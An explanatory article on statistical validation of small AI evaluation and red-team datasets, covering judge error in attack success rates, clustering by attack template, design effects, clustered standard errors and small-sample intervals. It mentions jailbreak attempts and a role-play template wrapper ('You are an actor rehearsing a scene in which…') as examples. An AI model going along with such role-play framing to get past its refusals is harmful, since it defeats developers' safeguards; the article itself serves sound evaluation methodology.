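# Validation methods for small AI evaluation and red-team datasets

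## What is being validated, and what counts as one sample?

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI system (a language model or an agent built on one) a series of tasks and record how it responds. Red-teaming is an adversarial evaluation in which people or other AI systems try to get the system to do something its developer has prohibited, such as giving directions for making a poison. Both kinds of evaluation produce a table in which each row holds one result, typically one response to one prompt, along with some facts about how the result was produced and a label from a judge. The judge is the person or AI system that decides whether the response was harmful or correct. The attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts that the judge counts as successful.

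Besides averaging the outcomes in such a table, researchers often fit predictors to it. These are regressions or machine-learning models that use some of the columns, such as prompt length or language, to predict the outcome. A good predictor could flag dangerous prompts, forecast a score on a test that hasn't been run yet, or help show which features of an attack make it work. But the usual ways of checking a predictor assume many unrelated rows, and these tables often have only a few dozen to a few hundred, many of them variants of the same prompt or attack.

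### Three jobs called validation

The word "validation" covers three jobs in this field, and data that suffice for one can be useless for another.

Validating a score means checking whether it reflects what people take it to reflect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) borrows two terms for this from psychology. A construct is an unobservable trait, such as reasoning ability, and a test has construct validity if it measures that trait. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) adopts the psychologist Samuel Messick's view that validation applies to the inference drawn from a score, never to the test by itself. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compared 56 benchmarks across 53 AI systems, found that few benchmarks, if any, had undergone construct validation.

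Attack success rates have the same problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found among them a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under "Political Activities", they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the system complied. The judge adds errors of its own. If α is the true rate of success, then on average

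measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In one of their examples two AI systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. (A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, would do it.) More rows would leave that gap exactly where it is.

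Validating a predictor means testing whether its forecasts hold up on rows it has not seen. For example, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tries to forecast how susceptible AI systems are to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a system's refusals. It sorts 2,622 attack prompts by type of harm and has to drop two types with only 18 and 26 attacks. A predictor can also pass this test when the score it forecasts is bad. If the judge mislabels long responses as harmful, a predictor that learns to forecast those mistakes will look excellent.

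Other claims are about which inputs matter. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, fitted a regression to find which features of the instructions given to attackers are associated with more successful attacks. If every role-play attack in a dataset is also long, a predictor can do equally well using either input, so its accuracy doesn't show which one matters.

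### Why the datasets are small

Expert attackers are expensive. Feffer and colleagues reused instructions from an exercise that paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours. Of the 19 human-run exercises they sort by number of attackers, 15 had fewer than 100. Even a large exercise can cover only a few questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested defences against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers received 800 applications, invited 405 people and had an estimated 183 active attackers. These attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each, on ten target questions.

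Labels cost money too. Feffer and colleagues had 20,812 responses, too many to read, so they used an AI system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to judge them. This provides more labeled responses but introduces errors from the judge.

Successes can also be scarce. In the human red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), success rates ranged from 9.4% to 17.2% depending on the family of attack, so 100 attempts at the low end yield about nine successes. Successes may well be rarer for serious harms. Attacks on the AI system GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when Feffer and colleagues' instructions named physical harm in general, but about 5% of the time when they named loss of life or the manufacture of ricin. Five successes in 100 rows give a predictor very little data for learning what separates successes from failures.

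The number of AI systems is the hardest limit to overcome, because a tester can write more prompts but can't create more frontier developers. *DEPART* (2026), a study of performance across languages, covers 54 languages and about 18 benchmarks but only seven AI systems. Feffer and colleagues tested five open-weight systems and one proprietary system they were authorised to access. They asked several other companies for permission to test their closed systems but got no reply.

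### An invented dataset

In a hypothetical exercise, a red team has 12 attack templates, which are reusable wrappers such as "You are an actor rehearsing a scene in which…" into which the attacker inserts a request. The team inserts 20 different requests into each template and uses no request in more than one template. It sends each of the 240 prompts once to a single AI system, and a judge labels each response. There are 48 successes, so the attack success rate is 20%.

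"Once" matters here because it means that each row in the invented dataset is a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method had up to 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single try. A request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

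The table records four inputs. The topic and length of the request change from row to row, while role-play framing and language are fixed within each template. Six of the 12 templates use role-play, and each template is in one language.

### Error on old rows and on new ones

An attack scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the predictor forecasts a number between the two. The training error is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome on the rows used to fit the predictor, and the test error is the same average on other rows. The two sets of rows must not overlap, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington.

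A predictor that memorises its training data illustrates why. Given a row, it finds the most similar training row and repeats that row's outcome. For a training row, the closest match is the row itself, so the training error is zero. Suppose the inputs are irrelevant and every attack has a 20% chance of success. On a new row, the memorised outcome differs from the real one with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, giving a test error of 0.32. A predictor that always answers 0.2 has half that test error, 0.16. The memoriser has overfitted, which *Generalization* in Dive into Deep Learning describes as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution.

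Statisticians split the expected test error at any given point into parts, here in the form that the textbook notes *Statistical Learning* give:

expected squared error = variance + bias² + irreducible noise

Variance is how much the forecast would vary if someone collected the dataset again and refitted the predictor. Bias is how far the forecast would be off on average over many such repeats. Noise is the error no predictor could remove, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for an attack with a 20% chance of success. The memoriser has no bias in this case, so its excess error of 0.16 is all variance.

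A constant forecast is biased when an input affects the success rate. Suppose role-play attacks succeed 30% of the time and the rest 10%. The constant forecast of 0.2 is then 0.1 away from the true rate on every row, which adds 0.01 to its mean squared error. A predictor that learns a separate rate for each group removes that 0.01 but adds some variance, because it has to estimate two rates. Whether the total error falls depends on how many independent results are used to estimate each rate, and the count of 240 rows is a misleading measure of that.

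### Which population?

The standard theory assumes that rows are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Rows are independent if knowing one row's outcome doesn't help predict another's, once the process that generates them is known. They are identically distributed if every row, including the future rows the predictor will be used on, comes from that same process. Red-team rows tend not to be independent, because rows from one template share whatever makes the template strong or weak. If all 20 rows of each template always had the same outcome, the invented dataset would contain 12 observations, each copied 20 times. If the template made no difference, it would contain 240 independent observations. Real data fall between these extremes, and the intraclass correlation measures where they fall. It is the correlation between the outcomes of two rows from the same template.

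The second condition depends on what the conclusion is for. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, recommend starting from whether people will use the predictor on new rows from groups already in the data or on new groups. If the red team wants a filter to catch new requests within the 12 known templates, the sample is its 240 requests. For a forecast about templates that attackers have not yet invented, the sample is the 12 templates. For a claim about AI systems in general, the sample is one system, so the data contain no information about how much systems differ. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five independent AI systems as essentially descriptive.

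Psychologists have long known about this mistake, which Herbert Clark named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. An experimenter tests some nouns and some verbs, finds a difference, and concludes that nouns and verbs differ in general. A fixed effect is constant across the population of interest, while a random effect varies from one member to the next, and the experimenter has treated the choice of words as though it couldn't matter. The templates in the invented dataset correspond to the words in this example. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the point to claims about GPT-4 and warns that intuition is a poor guide to which details matter, because a change of wording that doesn't affect people's performance may still affect an AI system's. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the same criticism to the evaluation of language models more broadly.

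"20% of attacks succeeded" is a safe description of what happened, but concluding that "this AI system is vulnerable to 20% of attacks" is an inference, as Chouldechova and colleagues use the word. That conclusion has no definite meaning until someone specifies the population of attacks.

### Inputs that change by row and inputs that change by template

Samples also have to be counted separately for each input. Request length can differ in every row, so the data contain up to 240 values of it, and short and long requests can be compared within each template. Role-play framing is fixed within each template, so its 240 entries are only 12 values repeated 20 times each. Any comparison has to be between the six templates that use role-play and the six that don't.

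| Input | Changes with | Values in the data | Comparison possible within a template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request topic | row | up to 240 | yes |
| Request length | row | up to 240 | yes |
| Role-play framing | template | 12 (six with, six without) | no |
| Language | template | 12 | no |

Suppose the role-play templates account for 30 of the 48 successes, in 120 rows (25%), and the other templates account for 18, also in 120 rows (15%). If a single role-play template produced 14 of the 30, the remaining five have 16 successes in 100 rows (16%), which is almost the same rate as the templates without role-play. The team then can't tell from the data whether role-play works or whether they happened to write one very good template that also involved role-play. Another 20 requests per template would double the table to 480 rows, but there would still be only 12 templates, each with one value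 of role-play, so only more templates would help.

Feffer and colleagues' experiment has this structure at a much larger scale. They took five real templates for red-team instructions and rewrote each for three domains of harm at three levels of detail, then ran 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions against five AI systems. After failed responses were removed, 20,812 rows remained. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't (p < 0.001). The level of detail varied within every template, so its effect can be compared within each one. But whether the instructions included examples depended on the original template, and only two of the five had them, Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's. There are ten ways to pick two templates out of five, so if examples had no effect, those two would still be the two most successful templates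 one time in ten.

Their regression rightly gives each template its own baseline. But explicit definitions of harm, like examples, vary only between templates and appear in two of the five. The regression therefore has to estimate an overall level, an effect of examples and an effect of definitions from five template averages, which leaves very little information about how much templates differ for other reasons. Feffer and colleagues concede that differences between the templates may account for part of both effects. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger AI system writing the attacks, but they used the same five templates, so the repeat can't separate the effect of examples from the effects of other features of the two templates that contain them.

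## How many independent observations does an evaluation dataset contain?

How many independent observations the 240 rows of the invented red-team dataset are worth depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ. Besides being the correlation between two rows from the same template, ρ is a ratio of variances:

ρ = variance of the templates' true success rates / variance of a single row's outcome

ρ ranges from 0, where every template has the same true rate, to 1, where each template either always succeeds or always fails. Suppose the six role-play templates succeeded 14, 6, 5, 2, 2 and 1 times in 20 attempts, and the other six succeeded 8, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. The usual analysis-of-variance estimator subtracts the spread that luck alone would produce and gives a ρ of 0.19, which rounds to 0.2. At a ρ of 0.2, the templates' true rates have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points around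 their average of 20%.

### The design effect

Let σ² be the variance of a single row. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, so the m rows of one template have a total with variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that template's average, (σ²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which is the form that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses. Averaging over k independent templates of equal size divides it by k:

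variance of the overall mean = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance if all km rows were independent. The bracketed term is the design effect, and the effective sample size is the number of rows divided by it. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 240 rows give as much information as 50 independent rows. The standard error of the attack success rate is the standard deviation of the estimate over hypothetical repeats of the exercise. It is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if all 240 rows were independent.

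As the number of requests per template (m) grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, which is 60 for 12 templates. Doubling the requests to 40 per template would give the team 480 rows but raise the effective sample size only from 50 to 55, whereas doubling the templates to 24 would raise it to 100 with the same number of rows.

Even a small ρ can produce a large design effect when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined score differences between AI systems with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose 14 subjects average about 859 questions each. The median ρ was 0.001, but for one pair of systems, a few subjects accounted for most of the score gap, which raised ρ to 0.036 and the design effect to 31.5.

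Borrowing a ρ from a different outcome in the same data is also risky. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions grouped by paragraph and found a ρ of about zero for the raw scores, but 0.064 for whether a score fell in the top tenth. A red team that cares about rare, severe failures should therefore estimate ρ on those failures, if it has enough of them. The effective sample size describes only variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting it into a formula for independent successes and failures is a first approximation, and that modeling the success rates themselves is sounder.

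### Repeated responses, variants and new sources

AI systems usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester can send the same prompt many times and get different responses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over n independent questions into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

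where K is the number of responses to each question. More responses shrink only the second part. In Miller's example the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first part 1/12 and the second 1/6. Going from one response to two then cuts the variance by a third, and going to six cuts it by five ninths, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller recommends averaging the responses to each question and computing the standard error from those averages, since pooling all nK responses would treat repeats as new questions.

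In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI systems name individual people in their answers, four systems each answered 120 prompts five times. The ρ within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Repeats can add much less information than that. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), AI systems labeled each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten labels were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the system and the instructions. With ρ at 0.5 or above, labels of one item can never be equivalent to more than two independent ones, however many are collected, because the limit is 1/ρ.

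Paraphrases and variants add more information than repeats but less than new sources. A reworded prompt may cause the AI system to fail because of its wording, but the underlying task, and most of what makes it easy or hard, stays the same. ρ, estimated from the data, measures how much a variant adds.

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

An analyst can allow for clusters without estimating ρ. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences, for questions that come in related groups. For a mean score it can be written as

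SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (Σ over rows in the cluster of (score − mean score))² )

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring the sum. Positive and negative deviations mostly cancel if the rows in a cluster are unrelated, but if the rows tend to have the same outcome, the deviations add up and the standard error grows. In the invented dataset, templates average four successes, so the template with 14 contributes 10² = 100 and the one with none contributes 16. The 12 squares add up to 168, so the standard error is √168/240, or 5.4 percentage points, about twice the 2.6 it would be if the rows were independent.

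Miller applied this to real results from Anthropic's AI systems:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 original problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, so the 2,500 MGSM questions provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage but have very different design effects, so a tester can't guess the correction from the type of benchmark.

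The cluster bootstrap reaches the same goal by simulation. The analyst draws 12 templates at random with replacement, keeps all 20 rows of each one drawn, and recomputes the success rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed rates is the confidence interval. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 such resamples and never resamples single rows, because that would understate the variance just as the ordinary formula does. For one set of results, the individual judgments no longer existed, and only an overall rate for 670 responses to 52 prompts remained. The paper cautiously calculates that interval as if there were 52 observations.

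Both methods require a record of which rows belong together. When there is no record, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers clusters from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and treats the number of clusters as unknown. This is better than assuming independence, but similar text is an imperfect sign of shared origin.

### An experiment with 100 problems

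These formulas are decades old. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well they predict the behaviour of real evaluation results, using data not used to estimate ρ.

The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns 100 grade-school maths questions into 250 templates and generates many variants of each template. Qiu took 20 variants per template, collected 64 attempts at each from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small AI system for mathematics, and simulated evaluations by repeatedly drawing 100 problems. Qiu varied the number of templates but kept the number of problems and the mix of difficulty fixed. Coverage is the share of simulated evaluations in which a 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool.

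| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

With ten templates, the ordinary interval misses the true value about half the time. Its width stays between 13.4 and 13.8 points across the table's rows, so the tester could not detect this from the output. Templates account for about three quarters of the variance in success between variants, and at ρ = 0.74 a set of 100 problems from ten templates provides about as much information as 13 independent problems.

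The second benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 submitted AI systems and simulated evaluations of 40 tasks each. Tasks from one repository were much less correlated than variants of one template, with a median ρ of 0.034. The standard deviation still rose from 7.1 points for 40 random tasks to 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two repositories, so those 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 random ones. Much of the correlation comes from some repositories having harder tasks, since the median ρ fell to 0.012 once Qiu adjusted for difficulty.

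### Planning from earlier results

A team that knows ρ in advance can choose how many templates to write. Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot of 15 original GSM-Symbolic questions and predicted how much the standard deviation would grow on the other 85. On SWE-bench, Qiu used ten randomly chosen earlier submissions as the pilot and the other 119 as the test, and the textbook prediction, the square root of the design effect, was noticeably inaccurate.

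| Design | Textbook prediction | With finite-pool terms | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench, 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench, 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench, 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

Each number is a ratio to the standard deviation of the baseline: 100 problems from 100 templates, or 40 random tasks.

The textbook formula assumes an endless supply of sources, whereas benchmarks have a fixed pool. If a tester draws t of T sources without replacement, and V of the N problems in each, the variance is approximately

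(1 − t/T) × B/t + (1 − V/N) × W/(tV) + A/(tV)

where B is the variance between sources, W is the variance between problems within a source and A is the noise from the AI system's random attempts. When t equals T, the tester has used every source and the first term disappears. The GSM-Symbolic baseline used 40 of 85 templates at one difficulty level and 30 of 40 at another, so its scores varied less than the textbook formula expects, and the growth from that baseline was larger. On SWE-bench, eight repositories are most of the ten that have at least five tasks, which is why the 8 × 5 design did slightly better than random tasks.

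These terms apply when the target is the average over a fixed pool, as it was for Qiu. They don't apply when a red team wants to know about templates nobody has written yet. Qiu also leaves them out when correcting intervals after an evaluation, multiplying the width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) with ρ from the pilot. This correction brought coverage for average accuracy to between 0.93 and 0.98 on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage reached only 0.76 with ten templates. Red teams often count an attack as successful if any of several tries works, so the correction may be unreliable for their results.

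Qiu's pilot took 2,560 calls to the AI system, more than the 1,600 needed for one 100-problem evaluation, so a pilot that size is worthwhile only if the team reuses the estimate. Using earlier public results requires no new calls, and on SWE-bench three past submissions predicted the typical ratio almost as well as ten. However, a typical ratio may not suit a particular AI system, because values of ρ varied across submissions from 0.007 to 0.073 (5th to 95th percentile). The GSM-Symbolic experiment covered only one system.

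Qiu also reports a mistake in the first version of the analysis, which separated pilot and test templates within each difficulty level. The same original question appears at two or three levels, so at least 28 of the pilot's roughly 35 questions also appeared in the test data in another form. Splitting by original question hardly changed the results for average accuracy, but coverage for pass@16 with ten templates fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The leak may explain only part of that drop, because the clean pilot also had 15 distinct questions instead of about 35. The same kind of leak can affect predictors when related rows end up on both sides of a split.

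Qiu also tested the correction on MATH-500, a set of maths problems with no record of shared sources, by treating its 35 combinations of subject and difficulty as clusters. When each simulated test took whole combinations, the formula predicted a ratio of 3.14 against a measured 2.87, and the correction raised coverage from 0.58 to 0.95. When Qiu instead kept the mix of subjects and levels constant, the ordinary interval had a coverage of 0.99 and needed no correction. The design effect will fit whenever some grouping explains variance, including a grouping by difficulty that the tester could have held fixed, so a good fit does not show that the problems share sources.

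### Thousands of rows from a few sources

Programs can generate a dataset of any size from a few human-written items. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 questions of one type from 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment, about 44 per rule. They report an average ρ of 0.896, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130. When they compared the top two AI systems rule by rule, the difference had a p-value of 0.51, compared with 0.15 when they treated all the questions as independent.

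The figure of 130 is probably too low. With a ρ of 0.9 and accuracy of 75%, the AI systems' accuracy would have to vary between rules with a standard deviation of about 0.41, and most rules would be almost entirely right or entirely wrong. De Silva and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 0.222, and only 7.3% of the pairings of a rule with a system had an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. Their intervals computed from rules are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a design effect near 10 and roughly 500 effective observations, less than a tenth of the nominal count. The discrepancy may arise because 0.896 is the reliability of a whole rule's average, which is much higher than the correlation between two rows when clusters are large.

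*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026), a project to sort patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency, is a more extreme case. Its test set had 17,942 rows, which a program generated from nine sentences by adding different greetings, time expressions and closing lines. One sentence about a fever and a rash became 446 rows, all labelled "urgent" because the original was, and another sentence accounted for half of the test set. Bayizere's software computes intervals by resampling the original sentences, and it withheld all results from this set. Resampling rows would have shown only how the score might change with more versions of the same nine sentences, not with new ones. Judging overall accuracy against the project's threshold would have taken 710 different sentences, assuming they were independent.

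Bayizere calls the rows "nine observations", though no one estimated ρ for them. With nine equal clusters, the ceiling is 9/ρ, so a ρ of 0.5 would allow up to 18 effective observations. The ceiling would be lower here because one sentence dominates the rows. Adding more versions of the same sentences would not raise it.

Bayizere names two exceptions. Variants add information if they change a sentence's content or grammar instead of its wrapping, or if the study is about the wrapping. The second exception matters in red-teaming, where 12 templates around one request are 12 observations for a question about templates but come from a single source for a question about requests. The origin of each row is also worth recording. In KinyaMed, the first-person and third-person versions of the fever sentence share so few words that the project's duplicate check would have missed the connection, and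 only the authoring record links them.

### When there are too few clusters

A clustered standard error estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample, and with few clusters the estimate is noisy and too low. It is too low because each cluster pulls the sample mean towards itself, which shrinks its deviation from that mean. With two equal clusters, the formula gives on average half the true variance. With one cluster, the deviations add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. The cluster bootstrap fails in the same way, since every resample of a single cluster is identical. In Qiu's SWE-bench simulations, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 0.82 with four repositories, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one.

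One common correction is to use a multiplier larger than 1.96. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026), standard practice with G clusters is to take the multiplier from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is then 2.20 for 12 clusters and 12.7 for two.

CR2, a correction published by Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey in 2002, scales up each cluster's deviations to offset that cluster's pull on the mean. For a simple average over G equal clusters, this multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1). In the invented dataset, the standard error rises from 5.4 to 5.6 points. With the multiplier of 2.20, the 95% interval for the attack success rate is about 8% to 32%, compared with 15% to 25% for the ordinary interval.

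The correction matters more for an input that is fixed within each template. If all 240 rows were independent, the 10-point gap between the role-play templates and the others would have a standard error of 5.1 points and be borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). Clustering by template with CR2 raises the standard error to 11.4 points, which is larger than the gap.

The wild cluster bootstrap tests whether an input has any effect in a regression. The analyst fits the regression without that input and calculates the residuals, which are the differences between outcomes and fitted values. For each template, the analyst then tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its residuals together. Adding the resulting residuals back to the fitted values creates an artificial dataset in which the input has no effect but rows from the same template remain correlated. The analyst repeats this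 many times and counts how often the artificial data show an effect at least as strong as the one in the real data. In *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb recommend including this method in most analyses of clustered regressions.

The bootstrap can't add information to a small dataset either. Feffer and colleagues' experiment on red-team instructions had five templates, which allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Reversing every sign gives an effect of the same size, so a two-sided p-value can't go below 1/16. According to *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), the usual clustered standard errors may also be unreliable when a few clusters are much larger than the rest, as in KinyaMed, or when only a few clusters have the feature under study, as with the two templates that contained examples. Newer versions of the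 bootstrap cope better with uneven clusters. But if all the data come from one source, only evidence from outside the dataset, such as Qiu's pilots, can show how much sources differ.

### Rows that share both a prompt and an AI system

When several AI systems answer the same prompts, each row belongs to two clusters, one for its prompt and one for its system. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, used 63 items and 12 AI systems to test whether earlier yes-or-no verdicts in a conversation sway an AI judge's next one. Across the 8,387 measurements, ρ was 0.066 among measurements of the same item and 0.026 among those from the same system. Temkit adjusted only for clustering by item, because its ρ was larger, and estimated an effective sample size of about 870.

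But there are far fewer systems than items. As a fraction of the total variance, items contribute 0.066/63, or about 0.0010, to the variance of the overall average, while systems contribute 0.026/12, or about 0.0022. Including both lowers the effective sample size to about 300. That is the right number for a claim about AI systems in general, if we can treat the 12 as a random sample of them. For a claim about only these 12 systems, the differences between them aren't a source of error, so 870 is closer to the right number.

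Shared prompts make comparisons between systems more precise. A hard prompt lowers both systems' scores, so much of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. By Miller's formula, if the two systems' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. *Who Gets Named* points out that applying the design effect for prompts to such a comparison would correct in the wrong direction.

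*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) handles both kinds of sharing with a mixed model, a regression that estimates separate variances for clusters and for questions within them. On 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions answered by six AI systems, a mixed model with a term for subject but not for individual questions gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two systems. Adding a term for questions lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired comparison. Mixed models can also miss clustering entirely. In an early simulation with weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores, the software estimated both variances as zero, so it's worth computing the clustered standard error directly as a check.

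*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) adapts the bootstrap to this layout by resampling prompts and AI systems separately. If a draw includes one prompt three times and one system twice, every row that combines them appears six times. No resampling method can give exactly the right variance for such data, a result that *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) credits to McCullagh. The pigeonhole bootstrap tends to overestimate the variance. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method becomes accurate as the number of clusters grows in both dimensions, which here are prompts and AI systems. This result gives little assurance to a team with thousands of prompts but only three systems.

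## How much can a score from a small test or red-team dataset show?

In the invented red-team exercise, the attack success rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about ±12 percentage points after allowing for the design effect and the small number of templates. If the rows were independent, the margin would be about ±5 points. With the wider margin, the team can rule out a rate of 1% but can't tell a fairly robust AI system from a weak one.

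These margins are usable because the dataset has a fair number of successes. With fewer rows or rarer successes, the usual formula for a margin of error becomes unreliable, even if every row is independent.

### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

The usual 95% interval for a success rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of rows. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With few rows, or a rate close to 0 or 1, the distribution is lopsided instead. The formula also uses the observed rate in place of the true one to work out the margin, so a team that sees no successes gets a margin of exactly zero.

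Suppose the true success rate is 5% and a team makes 20 independent attempts. The team has a 36% chance of seeing no successes, in which case the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. Over all possible results, the interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to measure how often different kinds of interval contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 rows. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 rows, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The 92.5% is an average that includes many rates near 50%, where the usual formula works well, so a red team whose attacks rarely succeed should expect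 the interval to contain the true rate less often.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from the candidate rate rather than the observed one. The Bayesian interval starts with all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes in n rows, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary.

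Here are all four for three templates in the invented dataset, which had 0, 1 and 4 successes in 20 attempts:

| Successes in 20 | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 4 | 2.5% to 37.5% | 8.1% to 41.6% | 5.7% to 43.7% | 8.2% to 41.9% |

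For all 240 rows, the Wilson interval is 15.4% to 25.5% and the usual interval is 14.9% to 25.1%. With this many rows, the choice of formula matters far less than accounting for the templates.

The Bayesian method had an advantage in these simulations because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that it assumes, which guarantees that its intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates that tended to be high or low, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

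They ran another simulation with clustered questions, in which each cluster had its own success rate. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Even intervals based on the clustered standard error had too little coverage. But the simulation's settings imply a very high intraclass correlation, about 0.6 on average, compared with 0.2 in the invented dataset. The comparison also left out the small-sample corrections that raised the margin here to ±12, so it isn't evidence against them.

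Scores for predictors, such as filters that flag harmful prompts, also need intervals. These filters are often evaluated with an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful prompts caught. F1 isn't a simple average, so the usual interval formula doesn't apply to it directly. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow on small datasets, while Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage.

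### When no attack succeeds

Suppose instead that none of the 240 attempts succeeded. If the true rate is p and the rows are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ with n = 240. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983.

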